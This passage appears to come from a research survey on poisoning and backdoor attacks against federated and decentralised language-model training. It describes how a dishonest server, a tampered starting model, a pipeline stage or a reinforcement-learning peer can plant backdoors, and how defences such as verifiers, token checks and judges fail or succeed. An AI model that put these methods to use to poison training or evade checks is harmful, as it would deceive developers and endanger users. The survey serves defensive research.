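Poison in the first stage was harmless by itself but reduced the amount the attacker needed in the second. Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone as using the same amount of poison as splitting it between the two stages, at 0.5% and 1%. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks might use different numbers of poisoned examples.

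The two stages depended on each other more strongly with PPO. Poisoning only the instruction data or only 5% of the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both made the backdoor work in the larger models. It did not work in Qwen3 1.7B even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments do not quite show this, because when the second stage was poisoned, the model never went through clean preference training and so had no deactivated backdoor to revive. A three-stage experiment comes closer to testing the claim. They poisoned the instruction data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with poisoned preferences, which failed to bring the backdoor back. This is evidence against an easy revival, though it does not prove that the backdoor was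 gone.

Sanderson and colleagues' result suggests that a federation should keep attackers away from the repair data. A server can do this by writing its own data. If it samples public data, as at Level 1, it depends on whoever contributed to that data, and if it lets clients carry out the repair, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, it has to trust those clients. The result may not carry over exactly, because Sanderson and colleagues tested preference training, whereas Ye and colleagues' repair is ordinary instruction tuning.

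Zhang and colleagues' single refusal also worked against a backdoor without using the backdoor's trigger. It lowered the attack success rate on triggered requests from 92.7% to 0.0% for Llama3 8B, and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama result is more informative because the backdoored Qwen model also complied with 58.2% of harmful requests that had no trigger, so much of the damage to it was a general loss of refusal.

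### Backdoors that survive

Other backdoors have survived later safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that made models insert vulnerabilities into code remained active through PPO safety training. In a model trained in stages by several machines, a backdoor planted by one stage survived safety training in 60% of cases.

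*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The attacker poisoned the pre-training data. In a model with four billion parameters, one backdoor succeeded in 92.0% of cases after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model had 32 attempts at each prompt, which favours the attacker. The backdoor was weaker in smaller models, succeeding in 51.9% of cases with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. A rarer trigger succeeded in only 10.5% of cases, even in the largest model.

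The difference probably comes from how closely the later training matched the planted behaviour. In the tests by Sanderson and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the later training taught it to refuse the same kind of request. The refusals carried over to requests that contained the trigger. Examples of refusing harmful requests bear much less on whether a model writes insecure code in answer to an ordinary programming question. The stage at which the attacker acted and the size of the model may also matter, and no experiment has separated these factors.

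A server might guess possible triggers and train the model against them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes earlier findings that such adversarial training may teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and keep the backdoored behaviour.

### Induced refusals

Repair with safety data is poorly suited to a model that refuses harmless questions on one topic. The aligned part of the data teaches refusal, which the attacker wanted to increase. The ordinary part could help, but only if it includes answered questions about the blocked topic. If that topic were a particular blood thinner, probably none of 1,000 general examples would cover it.

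*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* gives some evidence that safety training leaves these refusals in place. In its non-federated tests, Llama2-7B still refused 90.5% of questions about the targets when the training data contained 300 safety examples alongside 1,200 poisoned ones. The safety examples were part of the same training run, so this is not a direct test of repairing a model that has already been poisoned.

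Level 3 could even reinforce the attack. If the server asks the poisoned model to write ordinary questions and answers, and one of the questions concerns the blocked topic, the model will probably answer it with a refusal. That refusal then enters the repair set as an example of good behaviour. An outside model would answer the question normally.

The server can therefore repair a general loss of refusal without knowing anything about the attack, and it has a reasonable chance of removing a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. To repair induced refusals, it first has to discover which topic they concern. A few hundred answered questions about that topic might then be enough, although nobody has tested this in a federation.

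### Repairing once or throughout training

Ye and colleagues repaired the model once, at the end of training. So did Li and colleagues, who leave repair during training to future work. Noh and Baek ran constitutional training after every round but did not compare it with a single repair at the end, so no federated experiment has directly compared the two schedules.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning is partly comparable. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to protect a model during training. One mixes safety examples into the task data, and the other, Lisa, alternates between the two kinds of data while limiting how far the parameters move. *TRACE* (2026) identifies parameter merging as the dominant way to repair a model after training. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after it had learned to write database queries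 from harmless examples.

| Method | When it acts | Attack success | Task score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Lisa | During training | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| ConstrainedSFT | During training | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During training | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After training | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After training | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
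| One safety example | After training | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

ConstrainedSFT limits how much training can change the first words of a response, and STAR-DSS adjusts training with a safety signal for each token. Antidote deletes parameters that it identifies as harmful, and DirectionAlign resets some weights to their original values. On each schedule, one method removed the problem completely and another barely helped, so the choice of method mattered more than the timing. The comparison comes from the developers of the single-example method, and it involved no attacker.

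Timing also matters in a federation because an attacker who is still present can undo a repair in the next round, and Li and colleagues' results show that a few rounds are enough to do serious damage. The server's last repair therefore has to come after the last client update. Repairing earlier as well makes sense if people use the model while training continues, as they might with a phone keyboard, but it takes more computation. Noh and Baek's 50 steps in each of 50 rounds add up to 2,500, five times as many as Ye and colleagues' single repair.

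Later changes to the model can undo even a final repair. A hospital might, for example, fine-tune the repaired model on local records or compress it to fit its hardware. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* finds no reliable way to certify that a model stays safe through such changes, and recommends repeating the same safety tests after each one. These tests are needed whichever type of safety training is used. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models. None of them spread refusal across many components of the model while also preserving general ability and leaving the refusals correctable with small edits.

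## Attacks by the server, a pipeline stage or a reinforcement-learning peer

A server that can repair the model after the last round can also plant a backdoor then, with no later client updates to weaken it. The defences described so far assume that the server is honest and the attackers are clients, so they do not cover a malicious server or a tampered starting model. They also do not fit pipeline parallelism, in which each party holds only some of the model's layers, or decentralised reinforcement learning, in which the parties exchange answers instead of parameters.

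| Attacker | What it controls | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The combined model before release | The clients' updates, or their sum |
| Source of the starting model | The model every client begins with | Nothing from the federation |
| Pipeline stage | Some of the layers | The numbers that pass between layers, but no text |
| Reinforcement-learning peer | The answers it submits | The prompts and everyone's answers |

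### A server that plants a backdoor

*When the Aggregator Cheats* considers a cloud provider that runs a federation for medical, mental-health or legal advice and has a secret deal with an advertiser. Its server follows the training protocol and has no access to the clients' data. The provider wants the finished model to promote a particular clinic when a user asks for a recommendation, and to answer everything else as an honestly trained model would.

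To do this, the server fine-tunes the final averaged model just before release. Finding suitable data is the hard part. The paper compared three sources of data on Llama-3.1-8B in a medical federation with four clients. Each set had 200 examples, 10% of which contained the trigger. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers out of ten.

| Source of the data | Attack success | Score on ordinary questions |
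|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.69 |
| Written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the clients' own data produced a reliable backdoor without spoiling the ordinary answers. The server can recover an approximation of this data from the updates. The gradient of a weight matrix in the first layer is a combination of the vectors that represent the words in a client's batch, so the server can test which words in the vocabulary could have contributed to it. The test gives a set of words but not their order. An outside language model then uses these words to write plausible questions and answers, with and without the advertisement.

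The next table shows scores on ordinary questions, first without the attack and then with it. The server applied the attack to 20% of the uploads, using GPT-4.1 as the outside model, and the clients trained with LoRA at rank 1,024.

| Clients' data | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first dataset | 93% | 7.46 → 7.41 | 100% | 6.54 → 6.68 |
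| Medical, second dataset | 100% | 6.44 → 7.30 | 95% | 6.72 → 7.15 |
| Mental health | 93% | 8.36 → 8.81 | 92% | 7.73 → 8.78 |
| Legal | 88% | 7.71 → 7.94 | 82% | 7.19 → 7.38 |

The ordinary score rose in seven of the eight cases, probably because the models learned from GPT-4.1's fluent writing. The backdoored model would therefore score higher on an operator's quality test. The abstract gives the success rate as "nearly 100%", which is fair for Llama, but some Qwen runs with other settings reached only 75%.

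The advertising was detectable. On the first medical dataset, Llama's score for freedom from bias fell from 8.43 to 4.57 when the trigger was present. A tester who asked for a clinic would probably notice that the model always named the same one. Rephrased requests still set off the backdoor in 84% to 92% of cases.

The attack requires few resources. Recovering text from 5% of the uploads was enough for a success rate of at least 90% in every test. In one run that recovered text from 20% of the uploads, the attack added about an hour and a half of work, compared with nine minutes for all the averaging.

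It is less clear whether the attack works at the LoRA ranks that most federations use. A LoRA update has at most as many independent directions as its rank, so a low rank limits how many words the server can recover. At rank 512, the attack success rate fell to 72–75% for Llama but stayed above 90% for Qwen. The paper treats ranks of 256 and below as hard to train and concentrates on higher ones, but Ye and colleagues trained at rank 32 and Tao and colleagues at rank 8. The server usually chooses the rank, so a dishonest server could ask for a high one. Clients would have some reason to question this, because at rank 512 they would train and upload 16 times as many numbers as at rank 32.

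### What the clients can do

Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. When the server saw only the sum of four or six clients' updates, it still recovered enough words to succeed 98% to 100% of the time. A sum over thousands of phones would mix far more text together, but the paper tested only small federations.

Adding noise to the updates damaged the model more than it hindered the attack. With full fine-tuning, noise low enough for stable training cut the medical model's score from 7.69 to 3.69, and the backdoor still worked every time. *When the Aggregator Cheats* describes even this noise level as too low for a practical privacy defence.

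Clients can also compare the released model with the one from the previous round. The backdoor training changed the model 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as an ordinary round did. An attacker could avoid detection by keeping the change small, and an honest server could raise the same suspicion by repairing the model after the last round. Clients cannot tell from the size of the change whether the server taught the model refusals or advertisements. The server could settle the question by publishing the last average and the repair data, so any client could repeat the repair and compare the results.

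The most effective remedy in the paper's tests was for each client to fine-tune the released model on its own clean data. This cut the attack success rate from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 15% after 60 and 8% after 100. At five examples per step, 100 steps require only 500 examples. Such fine-tuning is easy for a hospital that runs the model itself, but not for one that uses it through the provider's website.

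In the second situation, the provider has simpler options than a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* acknowledges that a malicious server could edit the model directly, change its system prompt, or alter the documents it retrieves. The backdoor matters most when clients run the model on their own machines, where they can also inspect and retrain it.

### A tampered starting model

An honest server can send out a backdoored model if it relied on a tampered source. Li, Wang and colleagues studied an early form of this problem in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023). Their server used GPT-4 to write 10,000 labelled examples, trained a small text classifier on them and sent it to the clients as their starting model. The attacker had tampered with GPT-4's instructions so that 20% of the examples contained a trigger and a false label. The clients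 then trained on clean data for 50 rounds.

The table compares this with an attack by one malicious client that poisons its data but does not enlarge its updates. It gives the attack success rate when all clients had similar data. Each round included 15 clients in the 100-client setting and all ten in the ten-client setting.

| Task | Clients | No attack | One malicious client | Tampered starting model |
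|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 100 | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| Film-review sentiment | 10 | 42.1% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| News topics | 100 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| News topics | 10 | 0.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% |

A single client lost most of its influence in the larger federation, but the tampered starting model did not, because every client began with the backdoor. Accuracy on clean text stayed within about a percentage point of its level without an attack. The backdoor was weaker in an image classifier, where it succeeded 74% to 79% of the time.

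Defences that compare clients cannot detect this attack because it reaches all clients equally and none of their updates stands out, as *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (2024) explains. The backdoor may also grow stronger if the server keeps using the tampered source. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a system in which the server also uses generated data to combine the clients' models after each round. Clean local training may weaken the backdoor, but the server then reinforces it when it combines the models.

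These experiments used small classifiers, whereas a federation for instruction tuning would more often download a finished language model than train one on generated data. The closest evidence on downloaded models is the shell-command backdoor described earlier, which survived later training that was not federated. An operator who suspects such a backdoor cannot use the downloaded model as a safe reference, since it would already contain the backdoor.

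Clean training by the clients removed most of the clinic backdoor within 100 steps, while the backdoors in Li and colleagues' text classifiers weakened only slightly over 50 rounds. The triggers may explain part of the difference, because requests for a clinic are more likely to appear in clean medical data than the classifiers' artificial triggers are to appear in clean reviews or news.

### One stage of a pipeline

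Pipeline parallelism lets participants train a model that is too large for any one of their machines. Suppose a model has 16 layers and four machines hold four layers each. The first machine reads the text, runs layers 1 to 4 and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second. The second runs layers 5 to 8 and sends its activations to the third, and so on until the fourth machine produces the output and calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back from the fourth machine to the first, and each machine updates its own layers.

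Each federated client holds a complete copy of the model, so a server can compare its update with the others. In a single pipeline, each machine does a different part of the computation. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that robust aggregation then has nothing to compare. Each machine also has to trust what it receives from the one before.

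Lu and colleagues showed that one pipeline stage could ruin training by reversing the signs of its activations or sending random noise in place of gradients. When either attack affected 70% of the training steps, the perplexity of the language model OPT-350M on scientific abstracts rose from 23 to about 1,384. An operator would notice such a failure immediately. When the attacker reversed the signs in only 30% of the steps, perplexity was slightly lower than without an attack. The researchers attribute this to overfitting in the model trained without an attack.

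In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) describe the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. They divided Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into four stages, gave the attacker the second, and trained the whole model on conversations about finance. The attacker could change only its own four layers and could not read the training text or the model's answers.

Before the shared training, the attacker takes its own copy of the base model and trains only the layers it will control, until the copy answers harmful requests that contain a trigger and refuses those that don't. During the shared training, it gradually adds the resulting weight changes to its stage. The loss on held-out finance conversations was almost the same as in a run without the attack, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal it.

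Llama Guard 3 classified 80% of responses to harmful requests as safe after finance training without an attack. After training with the attack, only 6% were safe when the request contained the trigger. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model safety training on appropriate responses to dangerous prompts, but the backdoor still succeeded in more than 60% of cases. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start rather than gradually. The gradual version may have lasted because the other stages adapted to it during training, but the experiment did not test this.

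A stage with four of the model's 16 layers controls a quarter of them, but in a larger pipeline each participant would hold a smaller part and might have less influence. The attacker also needs to know the base model and which layers it will receive, though it could avoid the second requirement by preparing a separate change for every possible stage. Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model and one training set and left LoRA and all defences to future work.

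Split learning has a similar weakness. It usually divides a model between a client, which keeps the layers closest to its private data, and a server, which holds the rest. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks in which the server plants a backdoor in the client's layers through the gradients it sends back. In another attack, Dullahan, the server changes only its own layers after joint training ends, so checking the gradients does not reveal the attack.

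### Checking a stage's work

One way to check a stage is to repeat its calculation. In Lu and colleagues' defence, each machine keeps a copy of the previous machine's layers, runs them on the same input and raises an alarm if the results differ. Training then continues without the suspected stages. When half the training steps were attacked, the defence kept OPT-350M's perplexity on web text at 35, compared with 3,564 without the defence and 41 without an attack. The defended model probably had lower perplexity than the unattacked one because skipping stages reduced overfitting.

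Repeating everything is expensive. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, estimate that it takes up half of the available computing power. Their cheaper method places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it sees:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average activation in step $t$ across the machines that hold copies of the same stage, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the running average changes. The verifier measures how far each machine's activations are from this average, and does the same for gradients. It flags a machine whose distance is unusual compared with past distances. Suppose the middle half of those distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0. The conventional rule allows a departure from the median of 1.5 times the width of that range, so the verifier would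 flag any distance of 1.6 or more.

In tests with up to 176 workers and models of up to four billion parameters, the method detected attackers with an F1 score above 90%, meaning it found most attackers and raised few false alarms. The method assumes that fewer than half of the machines at each stage are malicious, that the first and last stages are honest, and that training begins with a period free of attackers.

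Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks that disrupt training. They also show theoretically that weak attacks that escape detection have a negligible effect on whether training converges. This guarantee offers little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can converge normally, as the one in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment did. The altered stage may also produce activations close to the usual ones on ordinary text.

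Repeating the calculation could in principle detect the backdoor, but only if the checking machine updates its copy of the layers independently. Its copy would then lack the attacker's additions, and the results would not match. If it instead received the latest weights from the attacker, both copies would contain the backdoor and the check would pass. No published work tests either defence against this attack.

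### Reinforcement learning with shared answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that developers often use to improve a model's mathematics or programming. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a fixed rule rewards them, for instance by giving 1 for a correct final answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

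$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If 6 of 12 answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1.

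An outsider has little opportunity to interfere with an ordinary GRPO system. Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because it uses no human preferences and the model generates the answers itself. Decentralised GRPO removes the second protection, because several machines generate answers and exchange them, and each trains its own model on the whole collection. The exchange takes very little bandwidth, since answers are only text, but honest machines then train on whatever a malicious one generates.

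The attack in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) works because every word in an answer receives the same advantage. Suppose an attacker wrote three of the 12 answers above, all correct but containing an irrelevant phrase. Half of the six rewarded answers then contain the phrase, and none of the six penalised ones do. The honest models therefore learn to write the phrase, even though it did not help to solve the problem.

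The main experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on four machines, one of which was malicious. The researchers tested four attacks and two defences over 100 training iterations. The success rate is the share of honest models' answers that showed the attacker's behaviour.

| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | With the token check | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% within 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
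| A false sum | About 90% | Not stopped | Worked until iteration 50, then faded |
| Code that loads the attacker's software library | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The third attack is the most dangerous because a user might run the code. The library could be harmless during training and become malicious later. The success rate was lower partly because the honest models' programs often did not need the library's functions.

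Attackers had more influence when each machine answered its own set of prompts, because a malicious machine then supplied every answer in its groups. In that arrangement, the false-sum attack worked almost as well with a smaller share of malicious machines. When all the machines contributed to every group, attacks failed if only a very small share of the machines were malicious. Hiding the correct answers from participants did not help, because an attacker could have the model solve each problem several times and take the most common result.

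None of the four attacks tried to make a model comply with harmful requests. That would probably be harder to do this way, because the prompts are mathematics or programming problems and an answer earns a reward only if it solves the problem. The experiments do show that a participant can plant unwanted behaviour without directly changing anyone's parameters.

### Checking a peer's answers

The token check tests whether the shared model could have written the answer. Each machine runs a received answer through its own copy of the model and checks that every token was among the 50 most probable at that point. This takes little compute, but it works only if all the machines hold the same model. It also misses anything the model might write by itself, such as a long answer or a simple arithmetic mistake.

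The second defence uses a separate language model to judge answers, and those judged malicious earn no reward. This works even if the participants train different models. The main judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accepted only 3.75% of answers with the irrelevant phrase and 1.54% of those with a false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the good solutions but also 37% of the answers with the phrase, perhaps because it concentrated on the mathematics. Blagoev and colleagues did not test answers written to deceive the judge, which they recognise as a likely next step.

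According to the paper's abstract, the two defences prevented every attack except the one that lengthens answers. This overstates how well the defences handled the false sum, which the token check missed and the judge stopped only after 50 iterations. For long answers, the paper recommends a length limit that suits the task.

A stricter check would repeat the generation exactly. Any machine could regenerate an answer and reject it if a single token differed, provided that all machines hold the same model, share their random seeds and use arithmetic that gives identical results on different hardware. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a perfect defence but did not build it. The system would have to assign the seeds, because a participant choosing its own could try different seeds until the model produced a long answer. Federated instruction tuning has no such check, because nobody else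 has the private data needed to repeat a client's training.

### Public projects

Several public projects train models in these ways. Ersoy and colleagues warn that their attack threatens systems that use decentralised fine-tuning like that of Petals, in which participants run and fine-tune large models together. SWARM, a framework for pipeline training over the internet, is vulnerable in the same way. Its workers exchange activations and gradients without verification, according to Dolatabadi and colleagues, who added their verifiers to SWARM and trained a model on 128 machines in different places.

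For reinforcement learning, Blagoev and colleagues name INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model from Prime Intellect, and SAPO, a GRPO variant from Gensyn, where two of the three researchers work. INTELLECT-2's participants all use the same model, so the token check and exact repetition would both suit it. SAPO allows participants to train different models, so the judge is more practical there. SAPO's participants check answers against known solutions on their own machines, but this catches only wrong answers, and the attacks in *Hail to the Thief* mostly kept the final answer correct.

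Gensyn has also developed Verde, a system for verifying machine-learning computations. Blagoev and colleagues suggest it as the basis for exact repetition. Its usefulness may depend on the kind of training, since Dolatabadi and colleagues cite Verde when describing verification based on saved versions of the model as ineffective against their attacks on pipelines. In late 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning but of no active system that paid its participants. Payment would give people a reason to submit false work even if they had no interest in changing the model.

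## How closely the experiments match real deployments

Most experiments on federated instruction tuning use about ten clients and make several of them malicious. This setup is reasonably close to a small group of institutions training a model together, although three attackers among ten is a pessimistic assumption even there. It is a poor guide to a federation of phones, where an attacker might struggle to control one client in a thousand.

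### Institutions and devices

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives typical ranges for these two kinds of federation. The last column shows Ye and colleagues' main experiments for comparison.

| | Institutions, such as banks | Devices, such as phones | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Thousands to billions | 10 |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction | 3 |
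| Data per client | Very large amounts | 50 to 1,000 examples | 500 examples |

Ye and colleagues' federation has as few clients as a group of institutions would, but each client has little data and only some take part in each round, as in a federation of devices. In a real group of ten hospitals, the server would normally receive all ten updates in every round, so a robust aggregation rule would have ten updates to compare instead of three. Li and colleagues' attack on chat models is closer to this situation, because all 15 clients took part in every round.

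Real institutions also hold different amounts of data. FedAvg weights each client's update by its number of training examples, so one malicious hospital with 40% of the examples would have more influence on the average than three attackers among ten equal clients.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, and argued that earlier research had assumed far too many attackers by letting them control 20% to 50% of clients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit for federations of devices at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into a phone's software to change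 its updates.

They argue partly from cost. They price a cheap phone at about $25, so buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead take over other people's phones, but would have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who managed this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of installations, but could probably control the server as well.

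Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested three classifiers under plain averaging. Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it by 3.7 to 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of federated learning as highly robust in practice. Simple robust aggregation rules kept the drop in accuracy below one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious.

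The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic are estimates from surveys and discussions with specialists, not counts of real attackers. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard. They also left out backdoors, which can need fewer attackers. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, eight participants among 80,000, or the same 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, were enough for a backdoor that worked half the time, provided they enlarged their updates.

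*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to how attackers get into the federation. Attackers who have to take over real clients may control less than 1% of all clients, while those who can create fake ones may control more than 10%, because a single computer can imitate many phones. Attackers can also take over a few real devices and use their data to make the fake clients more convincing. Mozaffari and colleagues expect large services such as Gboard to keep fake clients out, but they don't expect every application built on third-party software to do so. Having many clients therefore protects a federation from a large malicious share only if joining it is difficult.

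Researchers still use very different shares of malicious clients. *BadSampler* (2024) reports that its poisoning attack works within Shejwalkar and colleagues' ranges. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients and makes up to 30% of them malicious, which would require an attacker to control up to 3,000 clients.

In a small federation, even one attacker is a large share of the clients. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats 5% as the practical maximum for data poisoning and found that this share had a negligible effect on spam and malware detectors. But a single compromised client made up 5% of its federation of institutions, and would make up 10% of a federation of ten hospitals. Reaching 30% would require three of those hospitals to act together or to share a source of contamination, such as a dataset from the same supplier.

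Shejwalkar and colleagues think institutions face little risk from poisoning. They found data poisoning completely ineffective against institutions, even with plain averaging, and thought model poisoning unlikely because institutions sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. The data poisoning result does not apply to safety. Honest clients training a classifier supply correct labels that counteract false ones, but in instruction tuning they may have few refusals to contribute. In Ye and colleagues' tests, even one malicious client in ten clearly reduced safety. A contract may deter a hospital's management from sabotage, but it does not stop an employee from altering the training data or a supplier from selling bad data.

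The share of clients that are malicious can also be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested an attack that put false labels on images of circles. When half the clients were malicious, the attack achieved almost nothing because those clients held only 21% of the circle images. In another run, three malicious clients (30% of the total) held 64% of the circle images and did more damage, though the attack still succeeded only 12.6% of the time. For attacks on refusal, the corresponding measure is the attackers' share of the examples about harmful requests.

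### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

Arguments about realistic shares assume that honest data dilutes poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found little dilution when one developer trains on pooled data. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. Each main run used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size. They trained 72 models in total, including versions of the smaller models trained on half or double the usual data.

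The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their share fell more than 20-fold with no loss of effect.

A second set of experiments is closer to instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but answer them when a trigger followed. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

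These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pre-training would survive a developer's later safety training. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

### Why averaging may change the result

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of steps to learn a backdoor. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more examples in total, presumably because the same number of examples covered fewer steps. In pooled training, extra clean data puts more clean steps between the poisoned ones but does not make each poisoned step smaller.

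In FedAvg, it does. A malicious client takes its poisoned steps on its own copy of the model, and the server then multiplies the resulting change by the client's weight. Suppose there are $K$ clients with equal amounts of data, and one of them moves its copy by $u$ towards the backdoor in every round. If the others move neither towards it nor away from it, the shared model has moved by

$$\frac{T u}{K}$$

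after $T$ rounds. Ten times as many clients means that the attack takes ten times as many rounds.

A federated client can train on the same poisoned examples over many rounds, whereas Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning used each example only once. A federated attacker might therefore need fewer distinct examples than they did, but would still need to take part in enough rounds.

In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers, a backdoor planted by one malicious client in a news-topic classifier nearly always worked with ten clients but rarely with a hundred. This is some evidence that adding clients dilutes an attack, but the comparison is imperfect because the server sampled clients only in the larger federation, where the attacker may also have held less data.

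### One malicious hospital among ten and among a thousand

Suppose each hospital has 100 training examples, and one hospital poisons all of its own. In every round, it moves its copy of the model one unit towards the backdoor, which takes effect at three units.

| | Ten hospitals | A thousand hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned share | 10% | 0.1% |
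| Movement of the shared model per round | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Rounds until the backdoor works | 30 | 3,000 |

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that if one developer pooled all the data, the attack would work about equally well with ten hospitals or a thousand, since the number of poisoned examples is the same. With averaging, 100 rounds of training would be enough for the attack among ten hospitals, but among a thousand they would move the model only a thirtieth of the distance required.

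Sampling hospitals each round does not change the malicious hospital's average effect on the shared model. If the server picks ten of the thousand hospitals at random per round, the malicious one takes part in about one round in 100 and moves the model 0.1 units when it does, which averages about 0.001 units per round. There is a 37% chance that it is not picked at all in 100 rounds.

The malicious hospital could try to regain its influence by making its update 100 times larger, but a limit on the length of updates would prevent that. It could also claim to have 11,100 examples instead of 100, which would give it 10% of the weight among a thousand hospitals, the same share it had among ten. If the server counted no more than 1,000 examples per hospital, it would get only about 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence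 against data poisoning.

This protection depends on the poison coming from one hospital. Averaging does not dilute a backdoor that many hospitals pick up from the same contaminated dataset. Zhao and colleagues found that as more clients were affected, each needed less poison for the attack to reach a 60% success rate. For a large federation, a popular public dataset may therefore be a greater danger than a malicious member.

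A real attack on a group of ten hospitals could also fail. The example assumes that the malicious hospital shifts the model by the same amount in every round and that the honest hospitals' updates do not counteract it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected, although only a tenth of that client's data was poisoned.

### What the safety scores measure

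Phrase matching and MD-Judge disagree widely, so an operator could get opposite answers about whether a repair has fully restored safety, depending on which one they used. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, repairing the shared model with data from an outside model left it less safe than the unattacked model by phrase matching but safer according to MD-Judge.

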